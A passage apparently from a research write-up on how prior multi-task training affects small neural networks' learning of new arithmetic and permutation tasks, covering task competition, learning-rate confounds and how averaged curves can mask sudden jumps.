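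The set of 16 tasks also contained the successor task, yet it did far worse than the set of eight, partly because the network had learned its training tasks less well. Its accuracy on addition, for example, was 35%, compared with 86% for the network trained on eight tasks. Doubling the training gave each task as many examples as in the set of eight and closed about 30% of the gap in predecessor accuracy. The rest of the gap may come from competition between tasks in a small network. With 100 examples of predecessor instead of 20, the gap was smaller, with 98% accuracy for the set of eight and 83% for the set of 16.

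The two kinds of test can disagree for the same reason that $R_{\text{ideal}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ can. For permutations, Meng and colleagues fitted and tuned the linear predictors on 4,096 examples, while a network gets only 20 to learn a new task. Even training on the set of eight tasks helped little with other new problems. Accuracy after 20 examples was 8% for adding with remainders, below 1% for least common multiples and zero for sorting.

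The permutation experiments show that the measured benefit of earlier training can depend on the learning rates used in the comparison. After 20 examples of each new task, networks trained on 16 earlier tasks reached an accuracy of 33.6%, and networks without earlier training reached 34.3%. But the networks without earlier training used a learning rate 30 times as high, which lets the weights change faster. Earlier training raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points when both groups used the low rate, and by 3.0 points when both used the high rate.

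Since a single related task can matter so much, smooth curves like the one by Wang and colleagues could also be averages of many sudden jumps. Suppose a new task becomes learnable only if one particular task out of 16 is in the training set. A random set of four tasks includes it 25% of the time, a set of eight includes it 50% of the time, and the full set always does. Each single result is then all or nothing, but an average over many random sets, or over many new tasks that depend on different training tasks, rises gradually with $T$. Wang and colleagues averaged over 119 test tasks, which could have smoothed out such jumps. For a developer who cares about one particular new task, a single well-chosen training task might then help more than hundreds of random ones.
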